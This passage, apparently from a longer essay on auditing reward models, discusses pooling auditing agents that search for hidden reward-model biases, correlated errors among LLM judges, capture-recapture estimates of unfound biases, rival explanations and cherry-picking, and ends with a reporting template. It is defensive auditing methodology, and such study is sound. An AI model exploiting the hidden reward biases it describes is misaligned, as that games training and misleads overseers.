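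Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, reports a similar gain from pooling. A single agent solved the auditing game about hidden reward-model biases 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. But if agents succeeded independently, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). A rate of 42% with many agents therefore suggests either that they failed in the same ways or that the process lost some correct answers when it combined their findings. Anthropic developed the agents on this game, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

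For a reward model, the union of the findings from all runs is the best starting list, because the auditor can measure each candidate before reporting it. Keeping only the findings that appear in most runs would discard others before anyone had tested them. The intersection is a poor guide to importance, since the biases that appear in every run may just be the easiest ones to think of. The union also needs editing, because it can contain the same finding in different words or explanations that contradict each other.

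Majority votes are more useful when several models answer the same question, such as which response a principle favours. Even then, the votes may count for less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The effective number of independent votes among k judges with average correlation φ is

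k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. On a test of preferences between responses, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.0 independent votes.

Judge models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so replacing judges with more accurate ones may not make a panel more independent.

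### Estimating how many biases remain unfound

The overlap between two runs gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the runs find 12 and 10 biases, with 6 in common. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The second run found 6 of the first run's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all the biases. If its own 10 are half of the total, there are 20 biases and 4 remain unfound. The general formula is

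N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each run and m is the number found by both. This method, called capture-recapture, is common in studies of animal populations. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, trace its use for defects missed by software inspections back to 1992. They also give Chapman's version of the formula:

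(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4

The standard error of this estimate is about 3, so a rough 95% range for the total runs from the 16 already found to about 25. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, anywhere from zero to about nine could remain unfound.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists the assumptions behind capture-recapture estimates. The sources must be independent, the matches between them must be correct, every case must be equally likely to appear, and the population must be closed. A frozen reward model meets the last condition because its biases don't change between runs. Two runs that share a proposer probably violate the other three.

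Suppose the reward model has 40 biases, but the proposer can think of only 20 of them. Two runs that each find about half of those 20 could easily find 12 and 10, with 6 in common. The estimate from that overlap would be 20 biases in total, with 4 unfound, when 24 are actually unfound, and an auditor could not detect the error from the two lists.

The estimate can be too low even if the proposer could find every bias. Suppose 10 biases are obvious, each with a 90% chance of being found in a run, and 30 are subtle, each with a 10% chance. Each run finds 12 on average, and the two runs share 8.4, mostly obvious ones. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 8.4 ≈ 17, less than half of the true 40.

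Public health researchers know this error well. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives the example of a workplace death reported to the police and labour inspectors. The examining doctor will probably hear of it and record it as work-related too. The registers therefore overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimated total too low.

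Other errors make the estimate too high. If 3 of the first run's 12 findings and 2 of the second's 10 are false, and no false finding appears in both runs, the runs have 9 and 8 real findings. The estimate then falls from 20 to 9 × 8 / 6 = 12, of which the runs have found 11. Takamatsu and colleagues compare such errors to the "ghost" animals that genotyping mistakes create in wildlife surveys. Surveys never record a ghost animal again, so they overestimate the population.

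The auditor must also decide which findings match. The estimate is 30 if strict matching finds 4 in common, but 15 if loose matching finds 8. Here too, comparing what the findings predict is better than comparing their wording. The estimate can also be too high when runs are designed to look in different places, as might happen with AuditBench's two sets of tools, because such runs can share too few findings.

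More runs help only up to a point. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because two can't reveal whether they depend on each other. But *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that an estimate of the number of unobserved cases can rest on an assumption that the observed data don't constrain. Likewise, if ten runs share a proposer that can't propose a particular bias, the tenth run is no more likely than the first to reveal it.

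The auditor can instead treat the figure as a minimum. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* pairs Chapman's formula with Chao's lower bound, which is less sensitive to dependence between sources. In the example, 10 biases appeared in exactly one run and 6 in both, so the lower bound is 16 + 10² / (4 × 6) ≈ 20. The auditor can fairly report "probably at least 20, if the findings are genuine", but not "four remain". Another search with a different proposer would be a useful check, because finding ten new biases would show that the estimate of four was wrong.

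### Whether it is a problem that many explanations fit

Some researchers don't regard non-uniqueness as a defect, because an explanation can be a useful decomposition without being the only correct one. Findeis and colleagues take a similar view of constitutions. They propose using them to flag possible problems, label new data and build annotators that follow one person's preferences, none of which requires the constitution to be unique.

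One objection to the useful-decomposition view is that a decomposition can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. For example, "elaborateness" would mislead a developer who wanted to remove only the reward for lists. A defender of the view can answer that the developer should test the repair itself. That answer works for descriptions that agree on every score, but not for rivals that predict different scores, because at least one of them makes false predictions.

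Rudin and colleagues treat a large set of good models as an asset. They trained seven kinds of model to predict loan defaults, and test accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%. Scrambling one variable raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but barely affected an additive risk model. A lender could therefore choose a model that doesn't depend on that variable, with little or no loss of accuracy. Similarly, a developer could train several reward models and use one whose scores don't depend on length. An auditor doesn't have this choice, because the behavior of a deployed reward model is already fixed, even if many other models would have fitted the labels.

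Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, makes a similar case for natural-language explanations. Li's system, RashomonLLM, uses one language-model agent to write explanations, another to make predictions from them, and a third to revise the instructions when the predictions are poor. It then combines a set of explanations instead of choosing one.

Li's argument starts from a theorem about simplified explanations. Suppose an explanation fits the original data almost as well as the true model, with losses within ε₀ of each other, but does worse by at least δ on some group of inputs. If new data mix in an extra share λ of that group, the explanation's loss exceeds the true model's by at least

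λδ − ε₀

For example, let the loss be the error rate, and suppose the explanation "prefers longer" was within one percentage point of the true model. If it is wrong 50 percentage points more often than the true model on long, unbroken prose, and a policy's outputs include an extra 40% of such prose, its error rate is now at least 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.19, or 19 percentage points, higher than the true model's.

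RashomonLLM outperformed the methods it was compared with at predicting customer churn, patient survival and clicks on live-stream videos. But these were prediction tasks on tables of data, not tests of reward models. The theorem also applies to the combined explanation if that explanation is simpler than the true model and wrong about some group of inputs. Combining explanations helps when their errors differ, but not when they share an error, such as overlooking the effect of bold text.

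A third response is to change the models. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues that developers train models on their outputs, so their internal features and gradients can be arbitrary. Consider two possible rewards for a response with x list items:

r₁(x) = x

r₂(x) = x − sin(2πx)/π

The number of list items is always whole, and the sine term is zero at whole numbers, so the two rewards give every possible response the same score. But at whole numbers the slope of r₁ is 1 and the slope of r₂ is 1 − 2 = −1. An auditor using a gradient-based method would report that adding list items raises the first reward and lowers the second, although each extra item adds one point under both.

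Srinivas proposes training models to be smooth, which would rule out functions like r₂, and perhaps finding similar constraints for internal features, though which ones would work is still an open question. A reader commenting on the post suggests that the problem arises when models agree on nearly all the inputs that matter, because gradients then measure behaviour on inputs nobody cares about. This is another reason to test explanations of a reward model on readable edits.

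Training constraints would reduce some internal ambiguity, but if length and lists always occur together in the data, a smooth reward model can still leave the auditor unable to tell which one it rewards. A constraint may also make explanations agree only because it favours one form of description. Constraints can't help with a reward model already in use, so the auditor still has to test the rival explanations or report that they remain.

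### Cherry-picking among explanations that fit

When many explanations fit, someone can publish the most convenient one. Rudin and colleagues warn that companies that must explain their decisions but want to protect their models may give narrow, incomplete or misleading explanations. A lender could say that two factors were important without disclosing how it used them or whether others mattered.

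A company that has to explain a reward model can leave out an embarrassing principle, such as a preference for flattery, without writing anything false. Suppose each run of a discovery method has a 60% chance of including that principle. With five independent runs, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one will omit it, and the company can publish that run's constitution with a correct accuracy figure. A critic could also publish the run that makes the model look worst.

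A reader who sees only one constitution can't tell that it was selected from several. The auditor should therefore decide the number of runs, the tolerance and the rule for choosing among explanations before starting, then publish every run. Kaur recommends registering the categories, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. Dong did this for the studies that involved model calls, recorded planned departures as numbered amendments, and named the two analyses that weren't registered. Clarity is a good reason to prefer one explanation, as long as the report gives that reason and prints the alternatives.

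### What an adequate report contains

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the auditor tested, how the findings emerged and which other explanations survived. That requires at least:

- the object of the explanation, such as a dataset, one version of a reward model or a policy
- the claim in one sentence, including the kinds of prompt it covers
- the number of runs, the language models and instructions used in each, and the rule for combining runs
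- the fit on new data, compared with the same judge without the explanation, and the tolerance for calling two explanations equally good
- the size of each effect with its uncertainty, broken down by type of prompt
- the rivals tested, the predictions on which they differed, and the ones that remain
- the recall on planted biases and the false-alarm rate on clean controls, if the report claims that anything is absent
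- all the findings, including those that failed a later test

The sample size needs care when several measurements share a prompt. Kaur's reporting template asks for the correlation within such groups, because it reduces the amount of independent evidence. If three rewriters edit responses to each of 100 prompts, and their results for the same prompt correlate at 0.5, the 300 measurements are worth about

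300 / (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5) = 150

independent ones. A report that treated all 300 as independent would make its ranges too narrow.

The following finding uses the earlier example with four versions of each response and assumes that the four scores vary independently and by the same amount. The details of the search are invented.

> On how-to requests, version 3 of this reward model favours lists in long responses. Putting the same sentences into a list raised the score of long responses by 1.4 points on average (95% range 0.8 to 2.0) and of short responses by 0.4 points (−0.2 to 1.0), a difference of 1.0 point (0.2 to 1.8). The test used 100 prompts not used in the search. Four of the ten runs proposed a preference for lists, and the appendix gives the findings of all ten. The results count against a preference for length alone, which predicts that lists have no effect, and against a fixed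 bonus for lists, which predicts the same effect in long and short responses. They can't show whether the preference is for lists in general or only for numbered steps, because every list in the test was numbered. The search found 14 of 20 biases planted in copies of the model, so it could easily have missed others. The audit didn't examine the annotators' reasons, other kinds of prompt or retrained versions of the model.
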